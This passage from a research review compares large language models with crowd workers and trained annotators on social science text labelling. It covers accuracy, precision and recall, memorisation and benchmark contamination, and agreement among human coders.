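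The tweets were also harder. In the replication archive, the trained annotators' agreement on relevance drops from 93.9% for the older tweets to 85.6% for those from 2023. When Denney and DiGiuseppe gave the original instruction to GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model from 2026, it scored 91.1% on the older tweets and 84.2% on the newer ones. It too did worse on the 2023 tweets, but the missing examples hurt it far less than they had hurt GPT-3.5. (By 2026 a model could have met either set of tweets in training, so this can't serve as another memorisation test.)

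The 2023 sample was a weak check on memorisation because it was small, covered only two tasks, and differed from the earlier tweets in the subject of debate as well as the date. A better reason to doubt that memorisation drove the results is that ChatGPT could have seen the tweets in training without seeing their labels. The researchers had written most of the categories for their own work, and they deposited the replication data on 16 June 2023, six weeks after the last ChatGPT run. Unless the labels had leaked earlier, ChatGPT had to work them out from the codebook.

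### What the study established

A general-purpose model from early 2023 could label English texts about politics and content moderation by following a codebook written for research assistants, with no examples or training on the task. It matched the labels the assistants agreed on about as often as a pair of screened MTurk workers did for relevance, and far more often for stance. It probably beat the workers on framing too, though by less than the published ratios suggest. Each label cost around a thirtieth as much as one from MTurk, so the model would have been better value even if it had only equaled the workers on quality.

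How hard the test was depends on the task. Gilardi and colleagues stressed its difficulty, citing categories that their team had needed long discussions to define and the 50% agreement on policy frames. Denney and DiGiuseppe call relevance an easy yes-or-no judgment on which two trained people nearly always agree. They say that doing well on it shows only basic competence, and by that standard GPT-3.5's 70% was poor.

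Most of the limits that Gilardi and colleagues named concerned how far their findings would generalize. In the preprint, they acknowledged that they had used a single dataset and run a small number of tests. In the published paper, they called for work on several languages, other language models, prompts that include examples, step-by-step reasoning, and systems that learn from human annotators before suggesting labels themselves.

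Alizadeh and colleagues, from the same group, extended the data to 9,777 texts and reported in 2024 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat MTurk workers on all eleven tasks. Adding examples to the prompts helped on six tasks and hurt on five, with no pattern that the researchers could identify. The follow-up used the same codebook, worker filters and type of reference label as the 2023 study, so it wasn't an independent confirmation. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) has since found that crowd workers agree less with other people than language models do.

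Despite its own results, the Zurich group advised in 2024 that researchers label 100 to 250 texts by hand to check a model on any new dataset or task, however well it had performed elsewhere.

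## Other early comparisons with human annotators

In 2023 and 2024, many other researchers compared models with human annotators. Most, like Gilardi and colleagues, counted how often a model reproduced existing human labels. The scores ranged from nearly perfect to almost useless, sometimes for different questions about the same texts.

In *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2023) gave ChatGPT 795 tweets and asked whether each was implicitly hateful, meaning that it expressed hate indirectly. ChatGPT answered "yes" for 636 of them, or 80%. That percentage reveals little on its own, because annotators had already labelled all 795 tweets as hateful, and a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%.

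The 80% is ChatGPT's recall, the share of the texts in a category that an annotator finds. Precision is the share of the texts an annotator puts in the category that belong there, going by the reference labels. Huang and colleagues could learn nothing about precision, because they included no harmless tweets for ChatGPT to flag by mistake. Researchers often combine the two measures in an F1 score, which the lower one pulls down:

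F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In *Can ChatGPT Reproduce Human-Generated Labels?*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 sort about 2,300 tweets from the COVID-19 pandemic into anti-Asian hate, counterspeech (replies opposing such hate) and neutral. Its recall for hate was 0.97 but its precision was 0.35, for an F1 of 0.52. It marked 52% of the tweets as hateful, almost three times the 19% that trained annotators had marked, so a researcher using its labels would have overestimated how common hate was.

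### Where models matched people

GPT-4 did well on broad political concepts in short texts. *Large language models as a substitute for human experts* (Heseltine and Clemm von Hohenberg, 2024) compared it with experts on tweets and news articles from the United States, Chile, Germany and Italy. The labels covered whether a text was political, how negative it was, its sentiment and its ideology. GPT-4 was right up to 95% of the time. It did worse on longer news articles and very slightly worse on texts that weren't in English.

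The remaining errors had little effect on classifiers trained on the labels. Heseltine and Clemm von Hohenberg got almost identical results from classifiers trained on GPT-4's labels and on human ones. *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024) reports a similar finding across 14 tasks, with a median F1 only 0.039 lower for classifiers trained on GPT labels.

Kuzman, Mozetič and Ljubešić (2023) asked ChatGPT to identify the genre of web texts, such as news, promotion or instructions. Choosing from nine labels, it matched the reference label for 72 of 100 English texts and 75 of 100 Slovenian ones. A classifier that the researchers had trained on about 1,700 hand-labelled texts got 67 of the English texts right. The results led them to ask whether large annotation campaigns had become redundant.

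The evidence for that was thin. ChatGPT was right on 18 English texts that the classifier got wrong, and the classifier was right on 13 that ChatGPT got wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The classifier got 91 of the Slovenian texts right, although it had trained on other texts from the same collection. ChatGPT's score on the same Slovenian texts fell from 75 to 68 when the researchers translated the prompt into Slovenian.

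He, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *AnnoLLM*, tried to improve the labels with a method called "explain-then-annotate". They showed ChatGPT a few correctly labelled examples and asked it to explain why each label was right. They then put the examples and explanations into the prompt for text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, which labelled the remaining texts. The table shows accuracy in percent on three tasks, each with two possible answers.

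| Task | Instructions only | With examples | With examples and explanations | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a search query related to a keyword? | 70.0 | 67.8 | 75.6 | 71.5 |
| Does a passage support a yes or a no? (BoolQ) | 84.3 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89 |
| Does a word mean the same in two sentences? (WiC) | 59.8 | 66.4 | 69.2 | 80 |

He and colleagues concluded that their system matched or beat people on all three tasks, but on word meanings it was 11 points behind. They also describe every human score in their tables as "crowdsourced", but only the search-query score came from crowd workers. Three researchers had labelled 110 questions for BoolQ, and four annotators had labelled 100 items each for WiC. Only the four-point lead on search queries supports replacing crowd workers. That lead depended partly on sound explanations, since accuracy fell to 72.8% when ChatGPT wrote them without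 knowing the correct labels.

### Where models fell short

Across the five datasets that Zhu and colleagues used, GPT-3.5's accuracy was between 57% and 65%. On the hate speech tweets it scored 57.1%, slightly less than if it had answered "neutral" every time (58.7%). On tweets about the war in Ukraine, it found 83% of the pro-Russian ones but only 30% of the pro-Ukrainian ones, and marked most of the others "not sure". Accuracy also varied by topic within a task. When the model identified tweets' stances on pandemic measures, its accuracy was 74% for face masks and 45% for keeping schools closed. The prompts named the labels without defining them, so better instructions might have helped.

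In *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2023) tested 13 models on 25 English benchmarks. On the labelling tasks, the models reached "fair" agreement with people but didn't beat the best models fine-tuned for each task. They recommended adding language models to human annotation teams rather than replacing the teams.

Good results on public benchmarks may reflect memorisation. Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching (2023), in *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation*, guarded against this by using 11 datasets obtained from password-protected archives or directly from other researchers. The follow-up study *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2024) notes that the labels in such datasets are not public. Pangakis and colleagues turned the datasets into 27 yes-or-no tasks and gave GPT-4 the original codebooks where they could get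 them. Labelling more than 200,000 texts cost about $420.

Across the 27 tasks, GPT-4's median accuracy was 85% and its median F1 was 0.71, but F1 ranged from 0.06 to 0.97. On nine tasks, either precision or recall was below 0.5. The lowest precision was 0.03, meaning that about 97% of the texts GPT-4 marked as positive were negative according to the reference labels. Even two tasks on the same dataset had F1 scores of 0.26 and 0.81. Revising the codebook after looking at the errors usually helped only a little. Pangakis and colleagues concluded that researchers must validate a model on every new task, and recommended having experts label 250 to 1,250 texts to do so.

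They also tested whether GPT-4's consistency could reveal its mistakes. They had it label each text at least seven times at a temperature of 0.6. All the answers matched for 85% of texts, and accuracy on those was 19 points higher than on the rest. Heseltine and Clemm von Hohenberg used the same idea in a "hybrid" method, which raised accuracy by having an expert decide whenever GPT-4's runs disagreed. (*Testing the Reliability of ChatGPT for Text Annotation and Classification* (Reiss, 2023) found that such disagreements could be frequent with ChatGPT.) But an expert who sees only the disagreements will miss many errors. If GPT-4's overall accuracy was about 85%, the figures from Pangakis and colleagues imply that roughly two thirds of its errors were on texts it labelled the same way every time.

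Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues (2023) reached the most negative conclusion in *Chatbots Are Not Reliable Text Annotators*, but softened it in the journal version, *Are chatbots reliable text annotators? Sometimes* (2025). They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several open models label whether tweets from US news outlets were political and whether they contained an "exemplar". In communication research, an exemplar is a person mentioned in connection with a story, such as a patient in a report about hospital waiting times. Three trained research assistants agreed well on both, with alphas of 0.86 and 0.84.

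The language models did fairly well on "political". On "exemplar" their precision was low, and GPT-4 found as few as one in ten of the texts with that label (a recall of 0.1). DistilBERT, a small model that Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues trained on the human labels, did best on both questions, and only GPT-4 equalled it on "political". They therefore advised labelling texts by hand and training a small classifier on them.

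GPT-4's worst result came from a prompt that named the categories without defining them. In everyday English, an exemplar is a typical case or a model to imitate, so the name alone gave GPT-4 little indication of what the researchers meant. Prompts with definitions generally did slightly better, but no language model performed nearly as well as DistilBERT on this question.

### What predicted good and bad results

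Models did best when a category meant roughly what an ordinary reader would expect. The contrast between "political" and "exemplar" is good evidence for this, because the kind of text, the annotators and the models were the same for both. Pangakis and colleagues found that performance also depended on whether the task asked for a fact about the text or for a judgement. Length mattered too, at least for GPT-4 on news articles.

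Even a good annotator can have low precision on rare categories. Suppose 20 of 1,000 texts mention gun control, and a model finds 18 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, which is 49 texts. Its accuracy is 95% and its recall is 90%, but its precision is only 18 ÷ 67, or 27%, so most of the texts it flags don't mention gun control.

Agreement among human annotators did not always predict how well models performed. Gilardi and colleagues had found a moderate correlation between the trained annotators' agreement and ChatGPT's accuracy. But in the news tweets study, the research assistants agreed almost as well on exemplars as on politics, while the models did far worse on exemplars.

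| Study | Model | Task | Source of reference labels | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | ChatGPT, January 2023 | Implicit hate in 795 tweets | Annotators of an existing dataset | Recall 80%, precision not tested |
| Kuzman and colleagues | ChatGPT, February 2023 | Genre of 200 web texts | Two annotators trained in linguistics | Accuracy 68–75% |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Five tasks on tweets | Mostly crowd workers, trained annotators or the researchers | Accuracy 57–65% |
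| He and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Three two-answer tasks | The datasets' own labels | From 4 points above people to 11 below |
| Ziems and colleagues | 13 models | 25 social science benchmarks | Published labels | Fair agreement, below the best fine-tuned models |
| Pangakis and colleagues | GPT-4 | 27 yes-or-no tasks | The original studies | F1 0.06–0.97, median 0.71 |
| Heseltine and Clemm von Hohenberg | GPT-4 | Four political variables in four countries | Experts | Up to 95% correct |
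| Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, open models | Political content and exemplars in news tweets | Three research assistants and an expert | Good on politics, poor on exemplars |

### Three explanations for a mismatch

When a model's label differs from the reference label, the model or the human annotator may be wrong, or the text may have two defensible readings. All these studies counted matches, which doesn't show which explanation applies to a given disagreement.

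Errors in the reference labels can make a model's true accuracy very uncertain. Suppose a model matches the reference on 80 of 100 yes-or-no labels, so the study reports 80% accuracy, but 10 of the reference labels are wrong. If the model labeled all 10 of those texts correctly, they are among the 20 mismatches and its true accuracy is 90%. If it made the same 10 mistakes as the human annotators, those texts count as matches and its true accuracy is 70%.

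Huang and colleagues showed MTurk workers the 159 tweets that the dataset labeled hateful but ChatGPT did not, and scored the workers' answers from −1 (not hateful) to +1 (hateful). The average was −0.41, so the workers tended to agree with ChatGPT rather than the dataset. The average rose to +0.29 when workers also saw the dataset's explanation of what was hateful about the tweet, and was −0.52 when they saw ChatGPT's explanation instead.

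Many of these tweets probably have two readings, although some workers may have deferred to whatever explanation they saw. One tweet asked whether "identitarianism" was a more viable option than the "alt right" label. The dataset's explanation was that the tweet treated non-white people as enemies. ChatGPT, asked three times, gave one "yes", one "no" and one "unclear". The follow-up also covered only the disputed tweets. Workers might have rejected some of the other 636 labels, in which case ChatGPT and the dataset were both wrong about those tweets.

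Genre labels have a similar problem. A company's page about its product, for example, can both inform and promote. According to *The GINCO Training Dataset for Web Genre Identification of Documents* (2022), which describes the Slovenian texts, annotators could give a text up to three genres. Kuzman and colleagues nevertheless scored ChatGPT against a single genre per text, though they gave it credit when it named two genres and one was correct.

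A model can also be marked wrong for following its instructions. In the study of news tweets, the codebook classified foreign politics as non-political because the project was about the United States. The supplement to *Are Chatbots Reliable Text Annotators?* (2023) gives the example of a tweet about a politician's election to the Israeli parliament. But the definition of political content in the supplement's sample prompt includes any text that mentions an election or an elected official, with no exception for foreign news. A model that applied this definition correctly would have labeled the tweet political and been marked wrong.

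Pangakis and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may reflect mistakes by the people, the model or both. Using experts for the reference labels reduces human error but doesn't remove ambiguity. Human error matters less when the answer is a fact someone can look up, as in the party test in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* (Törnberg, 2024). One of Zhu and colleagues' five tasks, deciding whether a tweet came from a bot account, also had a factual answer. GPT-3.5 recognized only 23% of the bots' tweets.

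### Newer models and stronger comparisons

Bermejo, Gago and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis*, put more work into the reference labels. They used 210 Spanish news articles that mentioned a government programme to pay off towns' debts to suppliers. Annotators had to list and count the municipalities in each article, decide whether it criticized the municipal government, and identify the source and target of the criticism. The last two questions often required outside knowledge, such as which party a councillor belonged to. One researcher labelled every article, another researcher or an assistant labelled it independently, and the team discussed disagreements until it reached a consensus.

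The researchers then compared 146 university students, who took part for course credit, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four models scored higher than the students on every task, although GPT-3.5's lead in identifying critics wasn't statistically significant. The three stronger models also scored higher than the better half of the students. On the first three tasks, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the reference at least 70% of the time, while the students stayed below 70%. The expert team's second annotator had matched the first on 82% to 91% of articles, so the models came close to the experts but didn't surpass them.

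These students were probably better suited to the task than typical crowd workers, since most were Spanish. But they typically spent under six minutes per article, and two students who read the same article gave the same answer about criticism only 58% of the time. The result is strong evidence against paying students for one quick reading, but weaker evidence about trained annotators who have time to discuss a codebook.

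To account for some of the ambiguity, Bermejo and colleagues also separately scored the items on which at least two researchers had initially disagreed. Students and models usually did worse on these, which suggests some apparent errors were close calls. Still, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally did better on the disputed items than the students did on the rest.

In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, Haman (2026) introduced ContentBench, a benchmark meant to exclude all ambiguous cases. It consists of 1,000 invented posts about academic research, which a model must classify as sincere praise, serious criticism, sarcastic criticism, a question or a description of procedure. The reference labels come from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Haman kept a post only if all three chose the same label, then checked every label by hand.

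Haman tested 59 inexpensive models in September 2025. The ten best agreed with the reference labels on 97% to 99.8% of posts, at a cost of $1 to $5 per 50,000 posts. GPT-3.5 agreed with the labels on 79.6% of posts in the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of each category. Haman suggests that early findings that models were poor at interpretation may no longer hold.

The near-perfect scores show that cheap models can reproduce the labels of expensive ones on clear cases. The study didn't test whether they match trained people, because no team of human annotators labelled the posts. A mistake shared by all three reference models could remain in the reference labels unless Haman spotted it, and two of those models also wrote the posts. The comparison with GPT-3.5 is fair only on the balanced half, because Haman filled the other half with sarcastic posts that GPT-3.5 had got wrong.

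The models were weakest on sarcasm, with an average recall across the 59 models of 0.52 for sarcastic criticism and above 0.93 for every other category. One post praised a study's "exceptional" robustness because the result held "provided participant 12 remains in the sample". Only 12 models recognized this as criticism, and the other 47 took it for praise. The best models had almost no trouble with such posts, but Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, caught only 4% of the hardest ones. This is a problem for researchers who need to keep confidential texts on their own machines.

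Real sarcasm is often less clear. Bermejo and colleagues summarize a 2025 study by Bojić and colleagues in which 33 trained annotators and seven models labelled 100 short texts. Agreement on sarcasm was only 0.25 within each group, so no model could have scored well against the human labels.

Other early failures have become much rarer. In Denney and DiGiuseppe's re-run of the Zurich relevance task, for example, GPT-6 Luna made far fewer errors than GPT-3.5 had. Models still struggle with specialized concepts. Haman cites a 2025 study in which they consistently did worse than people at identifying how texts frame an issue. A 2026 study of ethnographic texts found that models were far too inaccurate to automate annotation reliably, even for features on which human annotators strongly agreed.

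## Tests using independently known answers and unseen texts

A model can't outscore the people whose labels serve as the answer key. If trained annotators are right about 90% of texts and a model is right about all of them, the model scores 90% and the annotators score 100%. Human answer keys also distort comparisons between models. As Törnberg points out, a classifier trained on the same annotators' labels learns their mistakes and gets credit for repeating them. This may have helped the small trained classifiers that did better than general-purpose models in several early comparisons.

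Both problems disappear when the correct answer is a recorded fact that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the text. Researchers can then score people and models against the same answers, and either can turn out to be more accurate.

### Guessing a politician's party

Törnberg asked annotators to guess a politician's party from one Twitter message and compared their guesses with the recorded party membership. The preprint, *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages* (Törnberg, 2023), covered only US senators and had two experts. The 2024 journal version added ten countries, a third expert and two conventional classifiers.

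For the US test, Törnberg drew 250 messages by Democrats and 250 by Republicans from the two months before the 2020 election, leaving out replies, shared posts, messages with links and anything under 100 characters. Some messages revealed the author's party by praising or attacking Donald Trump. Others required knowledge such as the parties' positions on a local airport in Oklahoma, and some, such as birthday wishes to staff, contained almost no clue. GPT-4, three researchers with PhDs in political science or related fields, and ten MTurk workers per message guessed the author's party. Törnberg trained the two classifiers, BERT and a simple program that counts words, on 10,000 other messages.

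| Annotator | Accuracy on the 500 US messages |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.4% |
| Experts, majority answer | 86.0% |
| Crowd workers, most common answer | 85.4% |
| Experts, average | 83.0% |
| BERT | 80.8% |
| Crowd workers, average | 80.4% |
| Word-counting classifier | 79.2% |

GPT-4 got 33 messages wrong, while the experts' majority answer was wrong for 70, a statistically significant difference. Törnberg found no message that GPT-4 got wrong when the human annotators agreed on the right party.

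The crowd's score is probably higher than ordinary MTurk work would earn. In a trial without strict quality checks, workers did no better than chance. Törnberg then admitted only US-based "Masters", hid four questions with obvious answers in each batch of 50 and, according to the preprint, rejected work that was no more accurate than guessing. A researcher with unlabelled texts couldn't reject work on that basis, because doing so requires knowing the correct answers.

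The experts' score may understate how well people can do, although Törnberg treats it as a reasonable upper limit. According to the preprint, the two experts did not specialize in US politics. People who study Congress for a living might have done better.

One message said that Down Syndrome Awareness Month draws attention to the vital role that people with the condition play in their communities. Two of the three experts and eight of the ten crowd workers guessed that a Democrat had written it, probably because they associate Democrats with support for minorities. GPT-4 correctly answered "Republican". When Törnberg asked why, it replied that Republicans often raise awareness of disabilities, sometimes in connection with their opposition to abortion.

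Törnberg warns that such explanations may be "post-hoc rationalizations". GPT-4 wrote the explanation after giving the label, so the stated reasoning may have played no part in the choice. Törnberg notes that people often explain their decisions this way too.

### How far the party result generalizes

People labelled only the US messages, although the article's abstract says that GPT-4 was more accurate than human coders across all languages and countries. In the other ten countries, GPT-4 was compared only with the two classifiers. It scored highest in every country, though not always by a statistically significant margin. All the models did worst in Sweden, where politicians rarely discuss politics on Twitter. GPT-4 did better in Turkey and Poland than in the United Kingdom, so language alone doesn't explain the differences.

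Word choice is also a strong indicator of party. The word-counting classifier, which ignores word order, came within about a point of the average crowd worker. Many other annotation tasks are harder to do from word counts alone.

A more basic limit is that most labels, unlike party membership, are interpretations of the text, so no official record shows whether a tweet is sarcastic or frames immigration as a threat. A model can use information about American politics to guess parties accurately and still misapply a codebook's definition of populism. Törnberg acknowledges that the result may not carry over to other tasks.

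Törnberg also tested GPT-4 on tweets by randomly selected ordinary users, to verify that it performed similarly on them. These users' party was unknown, so experts labelled the tweets, according to the study's code repository, cssmodels. Because the reference labels came from humans, this check can show whether GPT-4 agrees with experts on these tweets, but not whether it is more accurate than they are.

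*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) checked models' guesses against the party, Republican or Democratic, that 3,511 members of the forum Debate.org had stated on their profiles. GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.647 when given one member's arguments from a single debate on any topic, compared with 0.612 for the best conventional classifier and 0.5 for random guessing. Combining GPT-4o's most confident guesses about each person's political debates raised its F1 to 0.750.

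These scores are far below the 93.4% for politicians, even on political debates. Politicians in an election campaign have more reason to signal their party than forum members arguing about music or religion. Lee and colleagues didn't have people guess the Debate.org members' parties, so the study doesn't show whether people would do better than a model. Five people did label a sample of Reddit users, with an average accuracy of 85%, but they did so to check party labels that the researchers had inferred from users' activity in partisan forums, not to compare people with the model.

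### Memorised texts and memorised answers

A model can also score well on a test because the test was in its training data. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives an example from GSM8K, a public set of maths problems. One problem contains the words "Jerica is twice Louis' age". If a model given only "Jerica is" completes the phrase exactly, it has very likely memorised the problem, so a correct answer is little evidence of its ability to do maths.

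Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, separate two forms of contamination. In test-data contamination, the training data contains the test items and their labels. In task contamination, it contains other labelled examples of the same task, so a supposedly zero-shot model has already seen examples. They tested 12 models, all released by March 2023, on 16 classification datasets and compared each model with a rule that always picks the most common label. The models beat this rule much more often on datasets released before their training data was collected than on later ones. Conventional fine-tuned classifiers did about as well on the later datasets as on the earlier ones, so the later datasets weren't simply harder.

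The older datasets included BoolQ and WiC, and the models included text-davinci-003. He et al. used that model and those two datasets to argue that their explain-then-annotate method matched human annotators, so part of the method's 89% score on BoolQ may reflect memorization.

Release dates are imperfect evidence, however. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that scores on programming tasks sometimes rise on material newer than the training data. Li and Flanigan also found that models of the GPT-3 generation rarely did significantly better on uncontaminated tasks than always choosing the most common label. GPT-4 soon did much better on unpublished labels.

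A more direct check is to see whether a model can recite the test. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on econometric methods, reports giving GPT-4o the first half of each of 10,000 descriptions of bills from the US Congress. The model completed 344 of them word for word, along with 60 of 10,000 financial headlines from 2019. Telling it to ignore later information reduced the count for bills only to 330 and raised the count for headlines to 73. These counts are a minimum, because a model can benefit from having seen a text that it can't recite.

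The paper also attributes GPT-4o's success in predicting the bills' fate to memorisation. GPT-4o correctly predicted whether the House had passed a bill 91.2% of the time. But the House passed only 7.4% of the bills, so answering "no" every time would have been right 92.6% of the time. The recited descriptions are therefore much better evidence of memorisation than the accuracy of these predictions.

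Memorisation is a particular worry for the party test because web pages usually show a tweet next to its author's name, and a senator's name reveals the party. If a model's training data included the message, it may well have included the answer too. The tweets that Gilardi and colleagues used had no such answer attached. Törnberg's messages date from 2020, more than two years before GPT-4's release, so they could easily have been in its training data.

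Its score allows a rough check. Suppose a share *x* of the messages contained no clue, and GPT-4 guessed blindly on those and got all the others right. Its accuracy would be

1 − *x* ÷ 2 = 0.934, so *x* = 13.2%

Törnberg describes "a significant share" of the messages as nearly impossible to guess. Nobody has measured that share, but if it was well above 13%, GPT-4 was probably recalling who wrote some of the messages.

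The econometrics paper shows that a random sample from a fixed collection gives a fair estimate for that collection, even if the model saw some of it in training. The sampling therefore makes 93.4% a reasonable estimate for comparable US messages from autumn 2020. That figure may be too high for messages written after GPT-4's training, and memorization could account for part of GPT-4's lead over the experts.

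The paper's preferred remedy is to test an open-weight model with a known publication date only on texts written after that date. Confidential documents that were never online also work. Tests on recent texts are less conclusive for closed models, because companies may keep updating them. GPT-4o may have seen the data used in Lee and colleagues' study during training, since Debate.org is public and OpenAI doesn't disclose the model's training data. But its modest scores suggest that it wasn't simply recalling the members' profiles.

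### Labels behind a password

In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Pangakis and Wolken (2024) instead tried to avoid labels that GPT-4 could have been trained on. They used the 27 tasks described in the previous section, with the same password-protected data. They accept that some of the posts may have been in GPT-4's training data, but are certain that the labels were not.

GPT-4's scores on these tasks varied widely, with a median F1 of 0.71, and it gave too many positive labels. Recall was higher than precision on 20 of the 27 tasks, with medians of 0.83 and 0.65. Pangakis and Wolken therefore suggest using a model for a first pass and having people review everything it flags. GPT-4 did worst on tasks that required inferences about the surrounding conversation or cultural knowledge, such as telling national, racial and religious identities apart.

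They also trained BERT on human labels for the same tasks. With 250 training texts, BERT performed worse than GPT-4 on 18 of 27 tasks. With 1,000, it performed better than GPT-4 on 10 of the 14 tasks that had enough data. Some of that advantage may come from learning the annotators' habits, as Törnberg's argument about trained classifiers implies.

*Supervised Text Classification with LLM-Generated Training Labels*, an earlier version of *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, covers 14 tasks from protected archives. GPT-4's median accuracy on these tasks was 88%, but its median F1 was only 0.59, a gap typical of rare categories.

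Pangakis and Wolken suggest that GPT-4 may have scored lower on their tasks than on public benchmarks because memorisation inflated the earlier benchmark results. Their tasks also differ from the benchmarks in subject and difficulty, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of memorisation. The scores are more useful as an estimate of how GPT-4 performed on new social science labels.

Password-protecting a test set may not keep it out of training data. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even restricted test sets can enter training data indirectly, for example when one model learns from another's output. Researchers may also leak the data by sending it to a closed model. Later GPT-3 models did surprisingly well on the FOMC dataset, and Li and Flanigan suspect this kind of leak because the dataset's creators had already run experiments with the GPT-3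 series.

### Emotions and lies

The party test had a factual answer that the model might have memorised, and the protected datasets' unpublished labels came from human annotators. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) came close to avoiding both problems. They asked 123 social media users to submit 729 of their own recent posts and label each with the emotions it expressed, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Some posts may have been in training data, but the users' labels were new.

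Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, received the same instructions. The researchers took a majority vote within each group and compared it with the author's labels.

| Annotators | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
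| Three people similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Three people different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The models beat both groups of people on a task much closer to ordinary annotation than guessing a party is. Their advantage was almost entirely in recall. Voting may explain part of this advantage, because the models agreed with one another more than the people did, so more of their choices would have won a majority.

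Nobody did well, though. One author labeled a short post introducing a pet dove as love, excitement and optimism, although the text hardly conveyed those emotions. Other authors chose "neutral" for posts full of emotional language. The researchers couldn't verify what anyone had felt, and some of the authors' labels looked careless. An author's label is also the wrong reference if a codebook asks how a post comes across to readers.

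Researchers can check judgements about lying against a firmer answer when they know what really happened. People often do no better than chance at spotting lies. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results for 3,653 classification models and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% on an even mix of truthful and deceptive statements. That is well above unaided human judgement, but close to the roughly 70% that people reach when they score statements against structured criteria.

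Large language models were no more accurate at detecting lies than simple statistical classifiers. After adjustment for differences between studies, their estimated accuracy was 78.7%, compared with 79.9% for the classifiers. Only 12 reports had tested language models, so this is weak evidence about the newest ones. Lies inside mostly true accounts were even harder to detect. In *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025), the best result was 64%, from a fine-tuned Llama 3.

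Even in this field, few researchers had answers they could verify. Of the 289 reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed, only 36 used tasks such as describing an object or a video, where someone could check each statement. In another 75, researchers inferred who was lying from indirect evidence, in some cases the impressions of crowd workers, experts or research assistants.

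## Model–human agreement compared with agreement among people

When no official record shows the right label, researchers can check whether a model disagrees with people more often than people disagree with each other. If the model disagrees no more often, a mismatch between it and one person is weak evidence that the model is wrong.

### Fourteen political science tasks

Nakamura and colleagues made this comparison for 14 published studies. Thirteen came from three leading political science journals. They added the fourteenth, a study of climate change as a security issue in United Nations speeches, as a hard case because that concept is probably rare in models' training data. For each study, they picked one yes-or-no question, such as whether a campaign message attacks an opponent, and drew 100 texts at random.

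The three researchers, all doctoral students, labelled the texts themselves. They had no training for the tasks and didn't discuss difficult cases or look anything up. Thirteen models labelled the same texts. The oldest was Mistral 7B, a small open model from May 2024, and the newest was GPT-5.5, from April 2026. People and models used the same codebooks, which the researchers had drafted with GPT-5.5 from the published articles and then checked.

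Agreement among the three coders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02, no better than chance, for emotive rhetoric in parliament. The table separates the seven tasks on which the coders agreed most from the seven on which they agreed least.

| | Seven tasks with higher human agreement | Seven tasks with lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Average alpha among the three coders | 0.61 | 0.28 |
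| Alpha between models and coders, without Mistral 7B | 0.47–0.64 | 0.29–0.44 |
| Texts on which the coders split | 135 of 700 | 260 of 700 |
| Models' match with one coder when the other two agreed | 89% | 81% |
| Models' match with one coder when the other two disagreed | 66% | 65% |
| Disagreement among models when the coders were unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Disagreement among models when the coders split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

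Apart from Mistral 7B, the models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and they agreed less on the tasks where people also agreed less. On the harder tasks, even the lowest-scoring of these models agreed with the coders slightly more than the coders agreed with each other.

That can happen because both people's mistakes reduce the agreement between them. If two people each label 80% of texts correctly and make independent mistakes on a yes-or-no question, they agree on

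0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

of the texts. A model that was always right would agree with each of them on 80%. So agreement among people isn't an upper limit for a model, and a model that only equals it may be no more accurate than a single coder.

Crowd workers agreed with the three coders less than the models did. The researchers recruited 165 people in the United States and gave each of them 20 texts from one task, ten on which the models had agreed most and ten on which they had agreed least. The workers' average alpha with the coders was 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the models on the same texts, and the models were closer to the coders on 11 of the 14 tasks. The survey blocked copying and pasting to make it harder for workers to use a chatbot. The median worker finished in 12.8 minutes, which is under 40 seconds per text, including time spent on the codebook.

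### Texts that divide people and models alike

The three coders disagreed on 395 of the 1,400 texts. To find out whether the models had trouble with the same texts, Nakamura and colleagues set aside one coder at a time. They called a text clear if the other two coders agreed and ambiguous if they didn't, then measured how often each model matched the coder who had been set aside.

Setting a coder aside matters because when three people split on a yes-or-no label, any answer contradicts at least one of them. A model compared with all three would therefore seem to do worse on those texts, even if the split came from an accidental error. With the third coder left out of the definition of a split, random errors shouldn't affect the result. The models' match rate still fell by 23 points on the tasks with higher agreement and by 16 on the others.

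Models also disagreed with each other more on these texts. The researchers measured this with Gini impurity, the chance that two randomly drawn model labels for the same text differ:

2 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

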